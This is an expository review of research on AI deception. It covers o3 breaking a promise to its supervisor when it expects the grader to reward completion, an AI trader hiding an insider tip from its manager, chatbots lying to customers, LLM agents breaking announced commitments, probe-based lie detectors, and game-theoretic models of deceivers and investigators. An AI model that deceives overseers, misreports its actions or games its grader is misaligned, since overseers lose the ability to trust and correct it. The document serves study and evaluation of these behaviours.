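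### Changing what the model expects its grader to reward

A model may recognise an incentive in its prompt as a test and behave well for that reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the model's beliefs through training. The test for aims and side effects works similarly, by changing a planner's prediction.

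The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences.

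Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 runs per cell.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

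Whether the late version kept its promises depended far more on what it expected the grader to reward. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports.

The documents have to set two authorities against each other. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and the models assumed that the others would agree with it. A model that followed the grader might therefore have thought it was also pleasing the user. To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority (the grader, the leadership or the user). The method generally identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to that version's training, which had to overcome an existing preference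 for the grader.

### Varying what the listener knows

Shkolnikov adapted a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid an insider trade from its manager. In his version, a trading system called Alpha receives a secret tip about a merger and buys the shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one condition, Alpha reads in its prompt that Amy knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, it reads that Amy has already seen the tip and knows that Alpha received it early. Alpha's answer doesn't affect its profits in either condition.

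If D is the deceptive answer and T the truthful one, he measured the preference for concealment as

$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D)+P(T)}$$

before the model picked either answer. The preference was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma, and 13 for Qwen, when Amy did not know. This is the result one would expect from a model that conceals a fact because concealment can work.

The effect varied widely with the wording of the question, which the averages obscure. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" was the honest answer, but only 8 and 1 when the honest answer was "no". If the effect came from the model taking account of what Amy would believe, it should not depend so much on the wording. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, because the sentence about Amy's knowledge repeats that Alpha heard of the merger before it was public, and this repetition may itself push the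 model towards "yes". A useful control would attribute the same knowledge to somebody who never reads Alpha's report.

KnownLieBench also varies how trusting the simulated customer is. Across the eighteen models, agents under the incentive lied in about a quarter of conversations, however trusting the customer was. But in the eleven models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18 per cent of the time with distrustful customers and 58 per cent with trusting ones, and the share that customers detected fell from 72 to 32 per cent.

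That does not settle whether the agents adapted to their listeners. They could infer the customer's trust only from the customer's behaviour, and may have noticed it too late or not at all. They may also have changed how they lied without changing how often.

### Varying what the model learns about the listener's beliefs

Language models have been able to solve some problems about other minds for several years. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Thilo Hagendorff's finding that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. But Shkolnikov points out that Hagendorff's prompts state what the other agent knows and supply a goal that only deception can achieve, so they test whether a model can work out a deception but not whether it would choose one.

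Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, found that models matched adults on some standard tests, including false-belief tests, but did worse on harder benchmarks and on slightly altered versions of simple problems. Newer models may well do better. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) attributes models' success on one theory-of-mind task to general mechanisms for detecting divergence, rather than to something specific to minds. The ability to notice that an old photograph no longer matches a room might also help a model notice that a person's belief is out of date.

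The working definition allows for a general mechanism, since it does not specify how the deceiver must represent the target's beliefs. But the representation must affect the message. A model can pass every false-belief test and still tell a particular lie out of habit, just as a person who understands other minds can say "I'm fine" without thinking about the listener.

To test whether the dealership chatbot uses a model of each buyer's mind, an evaluator could tell it that one buyer treats a passed inspection as proof of safety, and that another knows the inspection skips the brakes but trusts any car with new brake pads. The car, the incentive and the buyers' access to the records stay the same. If the chatbot uses such a model, it should talk about the inspection to the first buyer and the brake pads to the second. Adding a buyer who believes the opposite of whatever the chatbot says would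 make the test stricter. Shkolnikov's follow-up on the wording of Amy's belief was inconclusive.

### How much of a mind the definitions require

Several recent definitions try to avoid the dispute over whether language models really have beliefs and intentions. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) first sets a low threshold. A system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, and does so because this helps it reach its goals. A system has a "goal" if ascribing one to it is useful for predicting its behaviour. Dung then compares systems along several dimensions, such as how likely they are to succeed and how well they understand their situation.

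A profile suits experimental results better than a single yes or no because it can record that a model lies often and without much skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, lied in about half of its conversations under the incentive, but distrustful customers caught 79 per cent of those lies.

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that a threshold this low counts honest mistakes as deception. For example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. John mocks her, so she shows him the phone to make him stop, and he is convinced. She caused a false belief because it helped her, but she believed it herself. The same is true of a chatbot that learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists and cites one of those forums to persuade a user. Dung agrees that a system's beliefs matter more than its goals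 if it has beliefs, so the dispute is mainly about systems that may not have beliefs.

For those, Thormann replaces beliefs and desires with broader states called g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q are states whose joint function is to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. They must also be separable, meaning that changing one while the other stays the same can change the behaviour. A thermostat qualifies, but only for g-beliefs and g-desires about temperature. A table doesn't qualify because it can't behave differently, and neither does an animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight.

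An entity then strategically deceives an agent about p if:

1. Its behaviour causes the agent to g-believe p, which is false, or keeps the agent from g-believing that p is false.
2. The entity g-believes that p is false.
3. It behaves this way because it g-desires that result and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it.

This definition fits the evaluator's questions better than any of the earlier ones. It explicitly includes the model of the target's mind, and its requirement of separable states closely matches the experiments. The evaluator changes the incentive to change what the system wants, or changes the facts about the listener to change what the system believes, and checks in each case whether the message changes. However, "belief" means very little in this definition. Thormann accepts that it would not work for humans, whose real beliefs and intentions should determine whether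 they have deceived.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* takes its intention-free definition from research on animal signals. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Because the definition refers to the sender's belief, an evaluator who uses it still has to check what the model believes.

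The survey distinguishes deception from hallucination partly by claiming that hallucination doesn't benefit the system. This is doubtful for a chatbot whose training rewarded confident answers, since a plausible guess may earn it a good rating. A better test is whether the system's belief conflicts with the one it gives the user. A chatbot that is guessing has no firm belief that could conflict with the user's, whereas the agent in KnownLieBench had just given the correct answer.

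### The view that models only play roles

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot's apparent beliefs belong to a character it plays. They imagined a chatbot with malicious instructions to sell cars for more than they are worth, and with weights that encode the cars' true values. On their view, the chatbot plays a dishonest salesman as an actor plays Hamlet, except that there is no actor with other aims behind the part.

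In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) distinguish this view from two related ones. On the persona selection view, a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training favours one of them, a helpful assistant. The persona selection view leaves open whether the model also has goals of its own. On the situational view, which they find implicit in the work of Smith and colleagues, models play a role in some situations and act on their own goals in others.

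Whether a deception originated with the model or its prompt may not matter to someone buying a car. The working definition does not depend on where a deceiver's goals came from, and a programmer gave Donald its desire to sell the car. Shkolnikov likewise allows the goal to come from outside and treats its origin as a separate question. In his experiments, giving the model a deceptive tactic rather than only a motive raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. That result matters to anyone who wants to blame the model rather than the author of the prompt, but the report to Amy is equally misleading either way.

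Role-play can affect whether a model has a real target. Smith and colleagues describe a model that was given the role of a secret service agent with a reason to deceive the president, and that addressed its reader as "Mr. President". If the model is writing fiction for a user who knows it is fiction, the president is a character and there is no real target. But a chatbot that plays a salesman to an actual buyer has a real target, regardless of what we conclude about the chatbot's mind.

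The role-play view also bears on what the system will do next. Berger and Dung expect a model that merely plays a deceiver to stop once it switches to a character without the same goal, and they suggest that users could end some kinds of role-play just by stepping out of the story. An evaluator can try this, but the test isn't decisive, because a good enough performance resembles real deception in most situations and different versions of the view predict different behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if a model never drops the character, it has the character's states and is no longer just playing it.

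### Reading intention from activations

Some researchers hope to detect deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from the activations whether, for example, a statement is true. If a probe could detect deception, an evaluator would not need to rerun the model and could catch a deceptive model even if it behaved perfectly during tests.

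*A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that "intends to mislead" and "has this pattern of activations" are different kinds of description, so a detector needs a known link between them. There may not be one pattern for each intention. A chess program that searches through possible moves can prefer one of them even though the preference results from the whole search and isn't stored in any single part of the program. If intentions are like this, it is a mistake to look for the circuit that contains one.

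In the same discussion, a co-author replies that interpretability is not hopeless, and that researchers need to investigate how intentions arise in the network but don't need a complete theory of this first. Researchers could also look for the parts of deception separately. Thormann's definition divides it into a belief that p is false, a desire that the target believe p, and an expectation that the message will make the target believe it. Each part may have a simpler counterpart in the network than deception as a whole does.

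Researchers can also test a proposed link by intervening on the model. Nguyen describes work in which probes recovered a story character's beliefs from the model's activations, and altering the activations along the directions the probes used changed how well the model answered questions about false beliefs. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model uses the information.

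There is less evidence on lies. In a pilot on 16 scenarios, the KnownLieBench study looked for a signal of the customer's entitlement inside two models. The signal was about equally strong under honest and deceptive instructions when the customer asked the question, but it was weaker under deceptive instructions when the model began to answer. The study warns against interpreting this as a belief or an intention. Even a clear signal of belief could belong to a character the model is simulating.

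Detectors also need reliable examples to learn from. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents new evidence that some models built to test lie detectors may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right, even though the test counts this as a failure. The evaluator's three questions can supply better examples, because a reading that tracks intention should change when the incentive changes, and a reading that tracks the target's belief should change when the model learns something new about the target. For now, internal detectors therefore depend on behavioural experiments, though they might one day replace them.

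### One case scored

The late version of o3 in the study by Højmark and colleagues looks like a clear case of deception. In its reasoning in one published run, the model recalls that leadership wants honesty and that the grader wants the tests to pass. It then plans to promise the supervisor that it will never use the editing tool, but to use the tool anyway, and calls this "explicit deception". It sends the promise and then breaks it.

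| Question | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the false statement follow the incentive? | The model broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs when it expected a reward for completing the task, and in 9 per cent when it expected a reward for honesty | Shown for breaking the promise, not shown for wanting the supervisor to believe it |
| Does it depend on what the listener knows or can check? | The researchers never varied what the supervisor knew | Not shown |
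| Does the message fit what the listener believes? | They changed the model's beliefs about the grader, not about the supervisor | Not shown |

The evidence of intention is mixed because the task requires the model to make a promise. The incentive affected whether the model kept its promise, but the model might have made it only to continue the task. The written plan shows that the promise was probably insincere in that run. It doesn't show this for the other runs, in which the model may have promised sincerely and then changed its mind. The researchers also selected this transcript as a striking example, so it may not be typical.

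The model may still have deceived its supervisor, even though the experiment did not show it. Højmark and colleagues were measuring whether the model follows its grader, so they did not need to vary the supervisor. An evaluator could test for deception by doing so in the same task. In one version, the supervisor would say that a promise is optional, and in another that it can see every use of the tool as it happens. If the late model still volunteered the promise when nobody was watching, but stopped making false promises to a supervisor who could see the tool in use, the evidence of deception would be much stronger. To test whether the model takes the supervisor's mind into account, the evaluator would also need a supervisor who distrusts promises but accepts a log of the changes as proof. If the model then left the promise out of its message and forged the log, it would be choosing its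 lie to suit its target.

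## What is kept and what is lost when whole populations are simulated

Before Donald answers any question, it simulates Ivan's reaction to every answer it could give. Researchers who study how deception affects a society need many agents that interact thousands of times, and simulating a mind for each one is rarely practical. They usually treat deception as a strategy, a label that fixes how an agent behaves, what it loses by behaving that way, and what it gains against every other strategy. Agents copy the strategies that do better, and the researcher watches which ones spread. For example, *Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) studies a population in which some defectors pretend to cooperate.

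Sarkadi distinguishes models of an interaction, like the car sale, from descriptive models, which track only the overall state of a society. He notes that models of strategies leave the agents' changing knowledge "implicitly assumed".

### Free-riders who seem to contribute

The 2021 model by Sarkadi and colleagues treats shared knowledge as a public good. In it, 100 agents play in groups of five. Each player puts either 1 point or nothing into a pot, which then triples and is shared equally among all five. If everyone contributes, each player gains 2 points. If only one player keeps its point, it gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4. Agents can also stay out of the game and receive a fixed 0.3 points.

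An open defector pays nothing, and other agents can punish it. A deceiver also pays nothing but appears to have paid, so ordinary punishers leave it alone and only an investigator can expose and fine it. (The paper calls investigators "interrogators", the word the 2019 paper used for the target.)

Deceiving has a cost, which Sarkadi and colleagues base on Interpersonal Deception Theory:

$$\text{cost} = n(1-t)(1-k) + 0.8\,n_I(1-k)$$

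The first term is cognitive load, the effort of keeping up the pretence. It grows with $n$, the number of agents who contribute or seem to contribute. The second term is leakage, the evidence a deceiver lets slip. It grows with the number of investigators, $n_I$. Communicative skill $k$, normally 0.5, reduces both. Trust $t$ is the share of agents who are not open defectors.

In a society of 50 ordinary contributors, 20 deceivers, 20 open defectors and 10 investigators, with trust at 0.8, the load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8 and the leakage is 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4. The model multiplies the total of 12 by 4/99 to scale it down to the size of a group, giving about 0.48. A deceiver saves 1 point by not contributing, so it finishes about half a point ahead of an honest contributor. An investigator finishes about 1.5 points behind an honest contributor because it loses points by questioning honest agents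 as well as deceivers.

In this formula, trust depends only on open defectors. If a society has none, trust is therefore complete and deceivers bear no cognitive load, even if half the members are deceiving the other half.

### The one arrangement that restored cooperation

Sarkadi and colleagues compared six games, with 1,000 runs of 100,000 rounds for each. Every run started with only open defectors. Pool-punishers give up 0.7 points in advance each round, whether or not anybody misbehaves, while peer-punishers give up points afterwards for each defector. The table shows the average outcome when agents always copy a strategy that earns more than their own. The remaining agents stayed out of the game.

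| Who polices the society | Contributors of all kinds | Free-riders of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-punishers and pool-punishers, with no deceivers in the game | 99% | 0% |
| The same punishers, with deceivers | 20% | 62% |
| Pool-punishers and separate investigators | 19% | 59% |
| Peer-punishers and separate investigators | 20% | 60% |
| Agents who both investigate and pool-punish | 13% | 60% |
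| Agents who both investigate and peer-punish | 77% | 16% |

Deceivers did much of their damage indirectly. When they entered the second game, the share of open defectors rose from almost nothing to 32 per cent, slightly more than the deceivers' 29 per cent.

Only the last arrangement restored cooperation, and Sarkadi and colleagues take this as support for decentralised regulation, in which members of a society check and punish one another case by case. But 74 per cent of agents in that society were investigators, and only 3 per cent were ordinary contributors. Investigators lose no points for questioning each other, so each one loses fewer points as more agents investigate. Agents who combine investigation with pool-punishment still give up 0.7 points a round when nobody is left to punish.

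The success also depends on a tiny margin. When agents sometimes copied a slightly worse strategy, the share of contributors in the last game fell from 77 to 28 per cent. The printed payoffs suggest why. If one ordinary contributor appears in a society of 99 investigators, it loses 0.5 points to a tax for policing, and each investigator loses 0.5 points by questioning it, both multiplied by 4/99. Investigators stay ahead only through their share of the tax, which is worth about 0.0002 points. Agents who never make copying mistakes will act on that difference, but others will often miss it. Once there are a few more contributors, they earn more than the investigators, and the policing starts to break down.

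The deceiver's skill also matters. A lone deceiver among 99 of these investigators loses 1.6 points to save 1, so deceiving isn't worthwhile, but it would be if the deceiver's skill were above about 0.7. Sarkadi and colleagues found that when skill approaches its maximum, deception takes over even under the best arrangement.

### Deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators

*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) reduced the problem to three strategies. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) restates the payoffs of one version, the Deceiver's Game X. Deceivers make others infer false beliefs, at a cost θ, and gain a benefit β when they meet a truth-teller. Truth-tellers and investigators are both honest, but only investigators check what they hear, at a cost γ.

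With β = 0.5, γ = 0.25 and no penalty for exposure, the agent in each row scores:

| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.5 − θ | 0.25 − θ |
| Truth-teller | θ − 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | θ − 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The scores measure advantage over the other agent, so whatever one gains the other loses. A truth-teller scores 0.25 against an investigator only because the investigator has spent 0.25 on checking an honest partner. When a deceiver meets an investigator, the deception fails and whichever spent less scores higher. This scoring matters because, according to Song and colleagues, the 2024 paper found that deception becomes stable only if agents care about doing better than others, rather than only about their own payoff.

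If θ is below 0.25, deceivers beat both truth-tellers and investigators. If θ is above 0.5, deceivers lose to both, and truth-tellers take over because they also beat investigators. Between these values, the game works like rock, paper, scissors. At θ = 0.4, deceivers beat truth-tellers by 0.1, investigators beat deceivers by 0.15, and truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25. Deceivers multiply while truth-tellers are plentiful, and investigators then multiply and displace the deceivers. Once deceivers are scarce, investigators lose ground to truth-tellers, who don't spend effort on checking.

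A fully mixed population cycles around the mix at which all three strategies earn the same. Each strategy's share of that mix is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. At θ = 0.4, the shares are 50 per cent deceivers, 30 per cent truth-tellers and 20 per cent investigators. The deceivers' share stays at half throughout the middle range because the margin between truth-tellers and investigators doesn't depend on θ, and the three margins always add up to 0.5. Lowering the net payoff from deception within that range therefore replaces investigators with truth-tellers.

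### A penalty that helps the deceiver

The full game has a further term, ε, for the penalty a deceiver pays when an investigator exposes it. As Song and colleagues print it, the deceiver's score against an investigator is

$$\gamma-\theta-\epsilon(\gamma-\theta)=(1-\epsilon)(\gamma-\theta)$$

When θ is less than γ, ε reduces the deceiver's gain, as a penalty should. In the middle range, γ − θ is negative, so ε reduces the deceiver's loss instead. At θ = 0.4 and ε = 0.8, the deceiver's loss to an investigator falls from 0.15 to 0.03. The mix at which all three strategies earn the same then shifts to 66 per cent deceivers, 8 per cent truth-tellers and 26 per cent investigators.

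In Song and colleagues' simulations, raising ε at θ = 0.4 likewise moved the cycle towards deceivers and investigators. They conclude that exposure penalties alone do not remove the cycle, but their simulations can't support a conclusion about penalties because ε acted as a discount. If the deceiver's score were simply γ − θ − ε, the population would still cycle at the same ε of 0.8, but with far fewer deceivers (19 per cent, alongside 73 per cent truth-tellers).

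### Fixed agents in a network

Song and colleagues placed 900 agents on networks and set θ to 0.4 and ε to 0. Each agent plays its neighbours. Adaptive agents then compare their total score with that of one neighbour and usually copy that neighbour's strategy if it scored higher. The other agents never change strategy. They represent AI systems that people might deploy against deception, and are either all truth-tellers or all investigators.

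On a square lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, fixed truth-tellers increased deception. When they were 13 per cent of the population, deceivers made up about 85 per cent of the adaptive agents. Fixed investigators, at 29 per cent of the population, raised the share of truth-tellers to about 66 per cent. In a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many neighbours, a handful of fixed agents was enough to change the outcome. The table gives the number of fixed agents that had the largest effect in each network.

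| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Resulting deceivers | Fixed investigators | Resulting truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Fixed truth-tellers backfire because they keep losing 0.1 points to every deceiver they meet. An adaptive truth-teller that repeatedly loses to deceivers will switch strategy, which deprives the deceivers of those points.

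Song and colleagues also report that the effects weaken beyond these peaks, and they advise designers to calibrate the number of fixed agents instead of maximising it. The figures for the fully connected population cast doubt on this. Once the adaptive truth-tellers have gone, an adaptive deceiver outscores an adaptive investigator by 0.5z − 0.15 points per encounter, where z is the share of fixed truth-tellers. Above z = 0.3, all the adaptive agents should therefore become and remain deceivers. At z = 0.3, that would make 70 per cent of the whole population deceivers, which matches the 70.0 per cent reported in the paper. The same reasoning for fixed investigators gives a threshold of 20 per cent and a share of 80 per cent, which also matches.

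The published percentages therefore look like shares of all 900 agents, although the paper describes them as shares of the adaptive ones. If they are shares of all agents, about 98 per cent of the adaptive agents on the lattice were deceivers at the peak. In the fully connected population, the decline after the peak would mean only that fewer agents were still adaptive. The early peak in the scale-free network needs another explanation, because 98 per cent of agents there were still adaptive.

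The good results for investigators also assume that investigation is perfectly reliable, which Song and colleagues list as a limitation. We can relax the assumption by letting investigators miss a fraction m of deceptions. An investigator that misses one loses points for the check and is also exploited, so the deceiver's average score against it is γ − θ + mβ. At θ = 0.4 this is −0.15 + 0.5m, so if investigators miss more than 30 per cent of deceptions, deceivers beat everyone again and there is no cycle. The game also has no false accusations, because its honest agents never make mistakes that look like lies.

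### What the label "deceiver" takes for granted

None of the three requirements appears in the calculations. The modeller assumes them when choosing the word "deceiver". An agent becomes a deceiver by copying a neighbour or by random mutation, so it never adopts the goal of causing a false belief. Its targets are whichever agents it meets. The 2021 game implies a proposition, "I have contributed", but the three-strategy game has none. No agent has any beliefs, and the nearest thing to a model of the target's mind is the skill parameter, which is the same for every deceiver.

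The strategies can be renamed without changing any result above. The deceiver could be a burglar, the truth-teller a household without an alarm, and the investigator a household with one. Burglary then costs θ and brings in β, and an alarm costs γ. The game describes exploitation that costs something to carry out and something to guard against. It applies to deception only where somebody has shown that deception has roughly these costs and payoffs.

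The functional account of Artiga and Paternotte fits such models better than the working definition does, since a strategy here spreads because of the payoff it gets from misleading others. But the modeller has to stipulate that the payoff comes from misleading. *Deception as mimicry*, which defends a functional theory, argues that game-theoretic approaches have failed to analyse deception adequately, partly because they rely on signalling games. Neither of the games above contains a signal.

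### Which conclusions about society survive

Some conclusions from simulated populations don't depend on modelling the agents' minds. A society that punishes only visible free-riding leaves an opening for free-riders who can easily hide it, whatever they believe or intend. If checking takes a lot of effort and deception is rare, agents who check will do worse than honest agents who don't, so checking will decline until deception becomes advantageous again. Adding honest agents who never check or learn can help deceivers thrive. A designer can use these claims about incentives after confirming that the real system has similar ones.

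Other conclusions depend on details that the label leaves out. The deceivers in the network study try to deceive everyone, including investigators who are certain to catch them, whereas Donald answers honestly when it expects a deception to fail. If deceivers could recognise investigators and tell them the truth, then at θ = 0.4 they would score 0.25 against investigators, as truth-tellers do, and would still beat truth-tellers by 0.1. Investigators would no longer hold them back, so the finding that investigators suppress deception holds only if deceivers have no useful model of whom they are facing. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) restores some of this detail by giving deceivers and investigators different levels of theory of mind.

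The number of deceivers is also weak evidence of how many agents are deceived. In *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019), believing is a strategy that receivers can drop. When lies benefit the sender and harm the receiver, most senders eventually lie and most receivers disbelieve them. In *When Less is More* (2025), senders and receivers also adapt to each other. The three-strategy game cannot represent a population of liars whom nobody believes, because its deceivers always succeed against truth-tellers.

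These models also cannot show that artificial agents would start to deceive. Sarkadi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that machines may pick up deceptive behaviour from interacting with others, but the agents in their simulation could do so because "deceiver" was already on the list of strategies to copy.

### Measuring deception in groups of language models

Researchers can now run small societies of language models and look for deception in what the agents say and do. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents said they would do next with what they did. The two differed in 44 per cent of cases when the rules did not permit lying, and in 65 per cent when they did. Most of the increase came from agents announcing an attack on one target and then attacking another. The rate of this behaviour rose from 17 to 34 per cent, while the rate of announcing peace and then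 attacking hardly changed. A mismatch is not necessarily a lie, because an agent may have meant what it said and then changed its mind.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) deals with that problem by having agents write a private plan before they make an announcement. When agents broke a commitment, they had usually described the breach in their plan. That is evidence of insincerity, though an agent can plan to break a commitment without planning to make anyone believe it. In a game where diners choose a cheap or an expensive meal, five Llama agents broke their commitments in 98.4 per cent of trials, announcing "expensive" and then choosing "cheap". They averaged 2.99 points each, almost the 3 points that everyone gets when all choose cheap meals. GPT agents broke their commitments about as often, but settled on expensive meals and earned 2 points each.

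A model with a "deceiver" strategy would have given both groups the same label, which implies a victim in each. But after so many broken announcements, the Llama agents may have stopped believing one another, in which case nobody was deceived. A researcher could check by asking each agent, after the announcements and before the meal, what it expects the others to order.
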